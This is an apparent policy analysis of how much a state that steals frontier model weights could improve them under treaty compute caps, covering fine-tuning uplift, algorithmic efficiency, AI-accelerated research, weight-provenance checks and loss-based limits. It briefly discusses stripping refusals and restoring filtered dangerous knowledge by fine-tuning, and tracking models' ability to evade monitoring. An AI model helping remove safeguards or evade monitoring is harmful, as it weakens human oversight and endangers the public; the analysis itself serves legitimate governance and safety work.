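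*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the best open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance from each model, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. "Slightly" is a judgment, since the institute did not fine-tune the models to check. Harvey's training raised GLM-5.2's score on document review by 14 points, so a released model is not always close to its limit.

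A commercial product comes closer to a worst-case test of a frontier model. In August 2026, OpenAI offered approved defenders a less restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. Yet OpenAI rated both models High and below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Each rating covers a wide range, so GPT-5.6-Cyber could still be much more capable than Sol without reaching Critical. OpenAI was also building a tool for defenders rather than trying to measure worst-case capability.

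Academic tests mostly measure whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) fine-tuned models pretrained without certain biology texts, and found that the filtering held up for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. More studies should report their fine-tuning budget alongside the result, as this one did. That budget was small by treaty standards. For the example model, 300 million tokens of fine-tuning would take 1.8×10^20 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the strictest cap. Filtering has been less durable in specialist biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and UK AISI concluded in October 2026 that filtering works for protein models but may not last.

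Researchers have not yet measured several things that matter for theft. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining training data limits an attacker. A state with its own archives might not face that difficulty. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field but can search for documents does as well as one that has that knowledge. Most studies also test only fine-tuning, and not other ways of changing a model, such as merging it with another.

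### From gpt-oss to a stolen frontier model

A stolen 2026 frontier model would be much more capable than OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss, even before the thief trained it further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and hacking, and GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI (2026) has rated Critical in hacking. The reassuring conclusion about gpt-oss therefore doesn't extend to these models.

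How much further training would add is a separate question, and the differences between the two cases pull in both directions.

| How the thief's position differs from OpenAI's | Likely effect on the gain over the source model |
|---|---|
| Stronger starting model | Unclear |
| More active parameters | Smaller for the same FLOP |
| No access to the developer's RL software or staff | Smaller |
| No record of what the developer's training covered | Smaller |
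| No stronger model to help produce training data | Smaller |
| More time, and room for failed runs | Larger |
| Private data and tools | Larger in the fields they cover |

It is unclear whether a stronger starting model would gain more from further training. In the 2025 test, gpt-oss never got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Models have improved a lot since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network in one of ten tries, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. At those success rates, RL has many more successes to learn from, so the lack of improvement in gpt-oss is weak evidence about these models. But a developer whose model succeeds that often has probably already trained it on similar exercises, in which case further training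 by a thief would bring diminishing returns.

A thief needs more compute to fine-tune a model that uses more parameters for each token. Gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion, a twentieth of the example model's 100 billion, so a gain that took 10^23 FLOP on gpt-oss-120b might take 2×10^24 FLOP on the example model if it needed the same number of attempts.

OpenAI's team also had help from better models, using o3 to make some of the biology tasks and a predecessor of o3 to write worked attempts at the security exercises. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, published in January 2026, found that open models fine-tuned with a frontier model's help closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model, a gap that a thief who already has the best model does not face.

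A state that stole the weights would have advantages over OpenAI in time and private data. Wallace and colleagues describe their own training sets as fairly small and incomplete, and their software as basic. They also think that more pretraining on specialist text might have helped, but o4-mini, which had been trained on more biology text, did no better in their comparison, which suggests that the gain would have been hard to achieve. A state could spend a year each on the data, the software and the pretraining, and its weapons laboratories might hold records that OpenAI could not have bought.

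The small gain in hacking in the gpt-oss results is a sensible starting estimate for a field in which the developer has already done a lot of RL, though a thief with a weaker team would probably do worse. For a field the developer barely touched and in which the thief has good private data, the gpt-oss results are likely to be too low, but nobody has run an experiment to measure by how much.

### A test designed for treaty assessors

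An assessor needs a curve that shows how much a given source model improves with more training. The invented scores below show what a useful result might look like for the example model.

| Version | Added FLOP | Score in the target field | Score on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Source model without refusals | 0 | 48% | 70% |
| Further trained | 10^22 | 51% | 70% |
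| Further trained | 10^23 | 55% | 69% |
| Further trained | 10^24 | 57% | 68% |

Of the 27-point gain between the first row and the last, 18 points are recovered ability and nine came from training. Seven of those nine were achieved within the strictest cap, and a cap ten times looser would have allowed only two more. This breakdown would be much more useful to negotiators than a statement that the fine-tuned model "did not reach High".

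The FLOP column has to include the compute used to generate the model's attempts, and the report should separately list the compute for failed runs, searches for good settings and synthetic data, because treaties may count them differently. A single long run can provide scores for most of the compute budgets if the team saves the weights along the way, but the early scores may be too low. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer attempts slowed progress at first but improved results later, so a thief limited to 10^22 FLOP would choose different settings from a team planning to use 10^24. The team should therefore do separate runs for at least the budgets closest to a proposed cap.

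Every version should have the same tools and the same number of tokens for each task. UK AISI does this well. It plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million per run, and shows the spread across ten runs. CAISI states which numerical format of GLM-5.2 it ran, and it checked its setup by reproducing some of the developer's scores.

Even careful testers get different scores for an unchanged model. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on an exploit-writing benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Its joint report with UK AISI later that month gives the same model 24%. An apparent 3-point gain from fine-tuning could easily be the same kind of variation. A tester needs roughly 4,400 independent attempts with each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53%.

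The hardest thing to estimate is how much the thief's missing knowledge would limit it, which the test could measure with two teams. One would work at the developer, with its software, task sets and staff. The other would work in a secure facility with only the weights, a fixed compute budget and whatever data a state might plausibly own. The difference between their curves would show the effect of know-how, which assessors now have to guess. Training the example model with up to 10^23 FLOP would use 70,000 to 280,000 H100-hours, or $140,000 to $560,000 at $2 an hour, so the chips would probably cost less than the engineers.

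## How better algorithms change what a fixed cap allows

A fine-tuning test shows what a given number of FLOP can do with today's training methods, but developers can do more under the same cap as methods improve. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this improvement. If one model needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a later one needs 2×10^24, efficiency has risen fivefold. The gain can come from the model's design, the training procedure or the data.

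### What the estimates measure

The usual estimate is that better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. MIRI takes this figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated how much less compute language models needed each year to predict text equally well. MIRI adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper also by Ho and colleagues, used benchmark scores instead of text prediction and estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

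A small experiment gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from different years and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP each. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

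The table shows what each rate would mean if it applied fully to a treaty cap.

| Yearly gain | What 10^23 FLOP can do after two years, in FLOP at the starting methods | Years until 10^23 FLOP could train the example model from scratch | Years until 10^25 FLOP could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.6×10^23 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 9×10^23 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 3.6×10^24 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Progress may have sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

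Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so that is not a sevenfold gain in efficiency. The pace also may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the code sample was small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

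No published estimate of yearly efficiency gains appears to cover post-training alone. The closest substitutes measure growth in ability over time rather than ability per FLOP. One is Ivanov's comparison of models with equally good pretraining. Another is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers were also spending more on RL during that period, so neither result can be converted into a yearly efficiency gain.

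### Why a stolen model may not get the full benefit

Much of the measured progress helps only when training a new model. A thief can't redo the stolen model's original pretraining on cleaner data, and switching to a different architecture usually means starting again. The thief can continue pretraining on better text, but this improves only the added training, which under the strictest cap is at most 0.2% of the example model's total.

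Some methods also work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how this can inflate estimates of efficiency gains. In its invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen about threefold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods might have matched 2.5×10^25 FLOP of training with the old ones, a 2.5-fold gain. An assessor studying a fixed cap needs the 2.5-fold figure because it compares the methods at the same amount of compute.

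Even a large efficiency gain in RL may add little to a model that is already close to its ceiling. In the earlier example, a thief with 10^23 FLOP could add only 0.03 points. If RL methods become six times as efficient each year for two years, the same 10^23 FLOP will achieve what 3.6×10^24 FLOP would have achieved at the start, and the gain will rise to 0.7 points. If they improve threefold a year, the gain will rise to 0.3 points. Greater efficiency brings the model closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling. A new method that does raise it could add much more, but the efficiency estimates don't show how often researchers find one.

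OpenAI's record is the best reason to expect more than this. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But OpenAI greatly increased its RL compute over that period, and a finished 2026 model already includes these improvements.

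### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The example model's 5×10^25 FLOP is therefore a realistic total for a 2026 frontier model.

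A cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore allow any state to train a model with that much compute from scratch, without stealing anything. Vladimir Nesov guesses in a discussion on backslashN's page that even Fable 5.0, one of the models that may have taken more, took only about 3×10^26 FLOP.

However, Anthropic achieved this with its own methods, which it believes are more efficient than its competitors'. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a state whose methods are two years behind would need up to 9×10^26 FLOP to match a model that took Anthropic 10^26, which is just within the cap. If it improves sixfold a year, the state would need up to 3.6×10^27 FLOP, well over the cap. Under the loosest cap, stolen weights are therefore valuable mainly because they contain the results of methods that the thief doesn't know. Stolen research notes could be as valuable, and would also help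 with every later model.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would keep most such models out of reach at first, but perhaps not for long. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three to six each year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after roughly 15 to 25 months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, though as a threshold for oversight rather than a ban.

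backslashN considers the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. This is a fair reply, but it gives negotiators little comfort, because nobody knows that amount.

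### Using the stolen model as a researcher

A stolen model might also find better training methods itself. The thief would run many copies of it as AI researchers to propose changes and test them on small models, then use the best changes to train the stolen model further. If this made the model a better researcher, the next round would find more improvements under the same cap.

Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes the usual test:

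r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If research input grows by 10% and efficiency grows by more than 10%, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but diminishing returns slow it. Davidson's r describes a whole industry, in which researchers can improve every stage of training. A thief under a strict cap can apply new methods only to post-training, so each discovery should improve the stolen model less than it would improve a developer's next model.

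Small experiments use little of a cap. A budget of 10^23 FLOP would cover 10,000 experiments the size of Patel and Han's largest. But a method's results in such an experiment, good or bad, may not carry over to a model with 100 billion active parameters. The thief would have to test the most promising ideas on the stolen model itself, and a single serious test could use up the whole budget.

### How much AI contributes to AI research now

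The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams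 Building AI* (2026).

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's estimate is slightly lower. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast is more a response to such evidence than a separate confirmation.

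The doubling in Anthropic's speed of progress in late 2025 could also have a simpler explanation, a one-time gain from large-scale RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still weak. If Anthropic's doubling was the same effect arriving later, a thief who ran copies of the model as researchers would gain less than METR's estimate suggests.

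AI agents have shown real but uneven research ability in direct tests. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. METR (2026) reports that only four of 18 respondents to an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding.

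Later models may be better at automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Compute for experiments is probably a tighter limit for a thief than for a developer. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that faster engineering produces a much smaller overall speed-up because engineering is only part of the work and researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, running 10,000 H100s for a quarter would cost about $44 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's spending. A thief with a hidden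 cluster of that size could have thousands of good ideas but be unable to test most of them at full scale.

### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen copy goes out of date quickly if developers keep working. METR's figure of 1.9 implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. By the end of that year, a copy stolen at the start would have been about as outdated as a two-year-old copy used to be.

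Further training can recover part of the loss. Ivanov estimates that newer post-training provides about half of the yearly improvement in the best public models. If that also held for Anthropic's models, a thief who kept up with public methods would still fall further behind each year, by almost a year of progress at the old pace. A strict cap would probably make this worse. The recent improvements in OpenAI's pretraining are especially hard for a thief to match, since they require a new or heavily retrained base model. Assessors may also have trouble measuring the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

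Under a treaty that halts frontier training, the stolen copy stays near the frontier for as long as the halt lasts. Suppose a thief breaks the rules and improves the copy by two points a year. A developer that gains ten points a year would easily outpace the thief, but a halted developer would be ten points behind after five years. Diminishing returns would probably shrink the thief's lead, unless the thief kept finding better methods.

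A thief who obeys the treaty has much less to gain from the halt. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the original developer may also post-train its existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP, and it has better staff and records. To get ahead, the thief would need private data or a better method than the developer's.

### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues try to prevent such gains by restricting research as well as training. MIRI expects inspectors to check monitored runs (those above 10^22 FLOP) against a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement, and to flag newer ones as violations. Because the state must hand over its training code, the whitelist could work well in declared facilities.

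The whitelist doesn't cover smaller runs or hidden clusters. If secret research raised efficiency sixfold a year, then after two years an unreported run just under 10^22 FLOP could do almost as much as 3.6×10^23 FLOP could at the start, which is more than the draft's post-training cap. If efficiency rose threefold a year, the same run could do almost as much as 9×10^22 FLOP could at the start. MIRI acknowledges the risk, calling its limits a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with pre-agreement methods, and that 10^22 is too little even with whatever illicit research discovers.

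In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose another approach, which is to limit the total compute that AI companies use to improve their models. They would count doubtful cases as capability work and largely ignore activities that use little compute. A similar limit on states would cover the thousands of small experiments that a cap on each run misses, but only those run on chips that inspectors know about.

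MIRI also warns that research restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread. Theft is one way such systems could spread. Inspectors who track a state's human researchers could miss work done by copies of a stolen model.

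## Choosing treaty rules for post-training

To close gaps other than secret research, negotiators could lower the post-training cap, count a model's past training, require a declared origin for every model, allow only approved methods, limit the size of clusters, or test finished models. These rules would all affect law-abiding users as well as thieves, and most would work only on chips and models that inspectors know about.

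### Lowering the cap

The table shows what lower caps would leave for the example model.

| Post-training cap | Attempts of 20,000 tokens | Attempts of 500,000 tokens | Time for 16 H100s at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 million | 250,000 | 6 months |
| 10^22 FLOP | 600,000 | 25,000 | 18 days |
| 10^21 FLOP | 60,000 | 2,500 | 2 days |

A cap of 10^22 FLOP would rule out repeating R1-Zero's RL run on the example model, which would take about 1.7×10^22 FLOP. It would still allow a pass through all US case law, and even 10^21 FLOP would be enough for a forecasting run like that of Afifi and colleagues. If the stolen model has already had a lot of RL, lowering the cap matters less, because 10^23 FLOP of similar training would barely improve it.

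Most legitimate users would not notice a cap of 10^22 FLOP, but companies that use RL to adapt large public models would lose out.

A low threshold is hard to enforce. Small hidden sites are difficult to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as a threshold falls, because more people become able to break the rule. Inspectors would never see a lawful post-training run unless negotiators also lowered the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

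### Counting ancestors and declaring origins

A rule that counts all the compute spent on a model and its ancestors would prohibit any further training of the example model under the two lower caps. Under the strictest cap, it would also stop a hospital from fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on its own records, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the model's original training used about 5×10^24 FLOP. Negotiators could permit such fine-tuning by listing public models that anyone may train further within a fixed compute allowance, while counting all past compute for every other model.

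Treaty drafters would have to decide what counts as a model's ancestor. If teacher models count, a small model fine-tuned on a few thousand of a teacher's answers would have all of the teacher's training compute added to its total. Almost any new model would also have unknown ancestors, because web text now contains so much AI writing. It would be simpler to trace ancestry only through weights and to count the compute used to generate training data separately.

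Either way, anyone who trains a model further would have to declare which weights they started from and who supplied them. This would mean little paperwork for users of well-known public models. Some companies would rather keep their starting model secret, as Cursor did at first with Kimi K2.5, but they could declare it in a confidential register.

Suppose a state trains the stolen example model in a declared data center or sells access to it. If the state claims it started from a public model, inspectors can compare the two. If it claims it trained the model from scratch, it has to account for 5×10^25 FLOP of computing, which its known chips may not have done.

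If the state keeps the stolen weights on a hidden cluster, inspectors have no file to compare or claim to check. Baker and colleagues separate verifying declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, and an ancestry rule helps only with the first. The rule does keep the state from using its declared chips for the stolen model, but 1,000 hidden H100s running at 40% of top speed could still perform about 1.3×10^25 FLOP in a year.

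### Tracing a model's descent from its weights

A hash of the weights file can't show that one model was trained from another, because a single training step changes the hash completely. Inspectors would have to compare the weights directly.

Two models trained separately from random starting values have almost unrelated weights. If we treat the weights as random numbers, two unrelated matrices of 100 million weights would typically have a correlation within about 0.0001 of zero. If further training changed a stolen matrix by random amounts a tenth as large as the weights, the altered copy's correlation with the original would still be about 0.995. With changes ten times as large as the weights, the correlation would be about 0.1, a thousand times the typical chance value. LoRA leaves an even clearer trace, because subtracting the original matrix from the altered one leaves only the adapter,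 whose simple structure would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

A thief can disguise stolen weights without changing what the model does, so a practical test that compares weights has to work on disguised ones. A strong match shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first, how much compute the thief added, or whether the holder had permission. Dated copies in a sealed register could show which came first. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a model trained only on another model's answers inherits none of its weights.

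The comparison also requires both files, and no developer would willingly give its weights to a rival state's inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Such a cluster could compare the files and reveal only whether they match, but they still list developing it as a research problem.

### Methods, clusters and tests

A list of approved training methods, like MIRI's whitelist, would not stop a thief from using old algorithms such as GRPO, which is already effective with a good set of tasks. Legitimate users would have to wait for approval before using better methods, including safer ones.

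To enforce the list, inspectors need to know what each chip is doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its type, model and chip-hours. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That could be accurate enough to slow a company down, but it is far too imprecise for a strict cap. If 6% of a year's work on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed went unnoticed, the hidden work would total about 7.6×10^24 FLOP, or 76 times the cap of 10^23.

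The draft treaty bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A lower limit would slow hidden training without capping the total amount, and would push more universities and small companies into monitored sites. The advantage of a cluster limit is that it applies even if nobody knows about the theft, and it restricts running the stolen model as well as training it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, which a very low limit might have to cover.

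Capability tests would catch a dangerous model however its owner made it, including through better algorithms or neglected fields. They would also delay releases and require developers to give outsiders extensive access. Amodei (2026) already proposes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Treaty tests should include further training, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. But inspectors can only test models that a state shows them. Negotiators also need to decide what happens to existing frontier models that fail.

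Monitoring how people use models could cover scaffolding, which training rules miss, but it would be much more intrusive and would also depend on knowing where the models run.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of compute. Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. Loss measures how well that process has worked, however much of the development was automated.

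Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss on OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain limit, based on loss "and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example with a successor to today's programs for reading a model's written reasoning.

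Unlike a FLOP cap, a loss limit doesn't loosen as pretraining algorithms improve. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan welcomes the data but lists three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't measure progress from RL, so a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The second is that companies could easily make their loss look worse, as the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad score on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch obvious tricks but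 might struggle with borderline cases, such as a change of training objective.

The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards RL, which may carry a greater risk of teaching a model unintended behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the delay to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

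Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These audited measures would be a better basis for a treaty than loss alone. A thief who uses only RL leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, so a loss limit would never apply to the improved copy.

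### Does the argument extend to compute caps?

Kaplan's warning applies fully to a compute cap that counts only pretraining. If the cap also counts RL, an operation uses the same amount of the allowance in RL as in pretraining, so the cap itself gives developers no reason to prefer RL. A FLOP count is also harder to fake than a loss score, since inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and how long they ran.

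The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter on post-training than on pretraining, but it could still push developers towards RL. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be worse than many existing ones, so anyone who holds a good older model would gain more by improving it than by training a new one. The same applies to someone who has stolen such a model, whatever the treaty encourages.

Counting all training toward the cap would shift some effort to methods that involve no training. Caputo observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that AI laws largely assume models improve by scaling up pretraining, while companies are turning to reasoning at the time of use. Negotiators should therefore expect progress to continue fastest in the methods the treaty does not count.

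### Making weight security an obligation

The other approach is to prevent theft by requiring every developer of an unpublished model above, say, 10^24 FLOP to protect its weights to a standard set by the treaty. This would also deny a thief the gains that no training rule can prevent, such as those from giving the model tools or using it unmodified.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. They would need much stronger security to reach level 4, which requires four independent layers of security, and more still to reach level 5, which requires eight. They would probably have to isolate the machines that hold the weights and let far fewer employees access them.

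They could also physically limit how fast data leaves those machines. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying the example model's 200 gigabytes would take 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The same connection could carry about 2 billion tokens of ordinary output a day, enough for many internal projects but not for a popular product. Models used only in-house would therefore be the easiest to protect.

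The usual objections are that such rules cost money and slow research. Both objections are serious while companies are racing each other, though a rule that binds every company at least doesn't put the most careful ones at a disadvantage. Slower research is hardly an objection under a treaty that already halts frontier training.

Verification is a bigger problem because inspectors who check a developer's security have to learn where it is weak, and some of them may work for the state most likely to attack. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. Inspectors from a third country could run trial break-ins and report only whether the developer passed, but both sides would have to trust those inspectors.

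Amodei's five principles for AI legislation do not include weight security. A treaty should protect research notes and code as well as model weights, because a limit on training gives developers a reason to store up methods they can't yet use. Larsen and colleagues warn that such methods could leak or be stolen, and a thief could apply some of them to a model it already has.

### A tolerable leak or a defeated cap?

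Nobody expects these rules to stop all training below the cap, so negotiators have to decide how much of it they can accept. The clearest disagreement so far is about loss limits, which don't restrict post-training at all.

Ivanov takes the more relaxed view. Among public reasoning models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year when pretraining quality was held constant, compared with 13.3 points for the best models overall. If closed models follow the same pattern, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that slowdown better than nothing and possibly the right amount.

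Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even more capable AI despite a limit on loss. They still support Pachocki's proposal because an incomplete limit gains time and can lead to stricter ones. They would change their minds if it took the place of better rules.

The two views differ mainly on whether danger grows steadily or jumps at some level of ability. Suppose a model could automate AI research once it scored 20 points higher than it does today. It would reach that level in 18 months without the limit, at 13.3 points a year, and in just under three years with it, at 6.9 points a year. For someone worried about that threshold, the limit only postpones the problem, though the extra 17 months could be valuable if governments used them well.

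A thief under a strict compute cap could do much less RL than the developers in Ivanov's comparison, so the stolen model should gain fewer than 6.9 points a year. This makes the leak easier to tolerate under a cap of 10^23 FLOP than under one of 10^25, unless the stolen model is already close to automating AI research. In that case, even a small improvement could be enough to get it there, and preventing the theft matters more than the exact cap.
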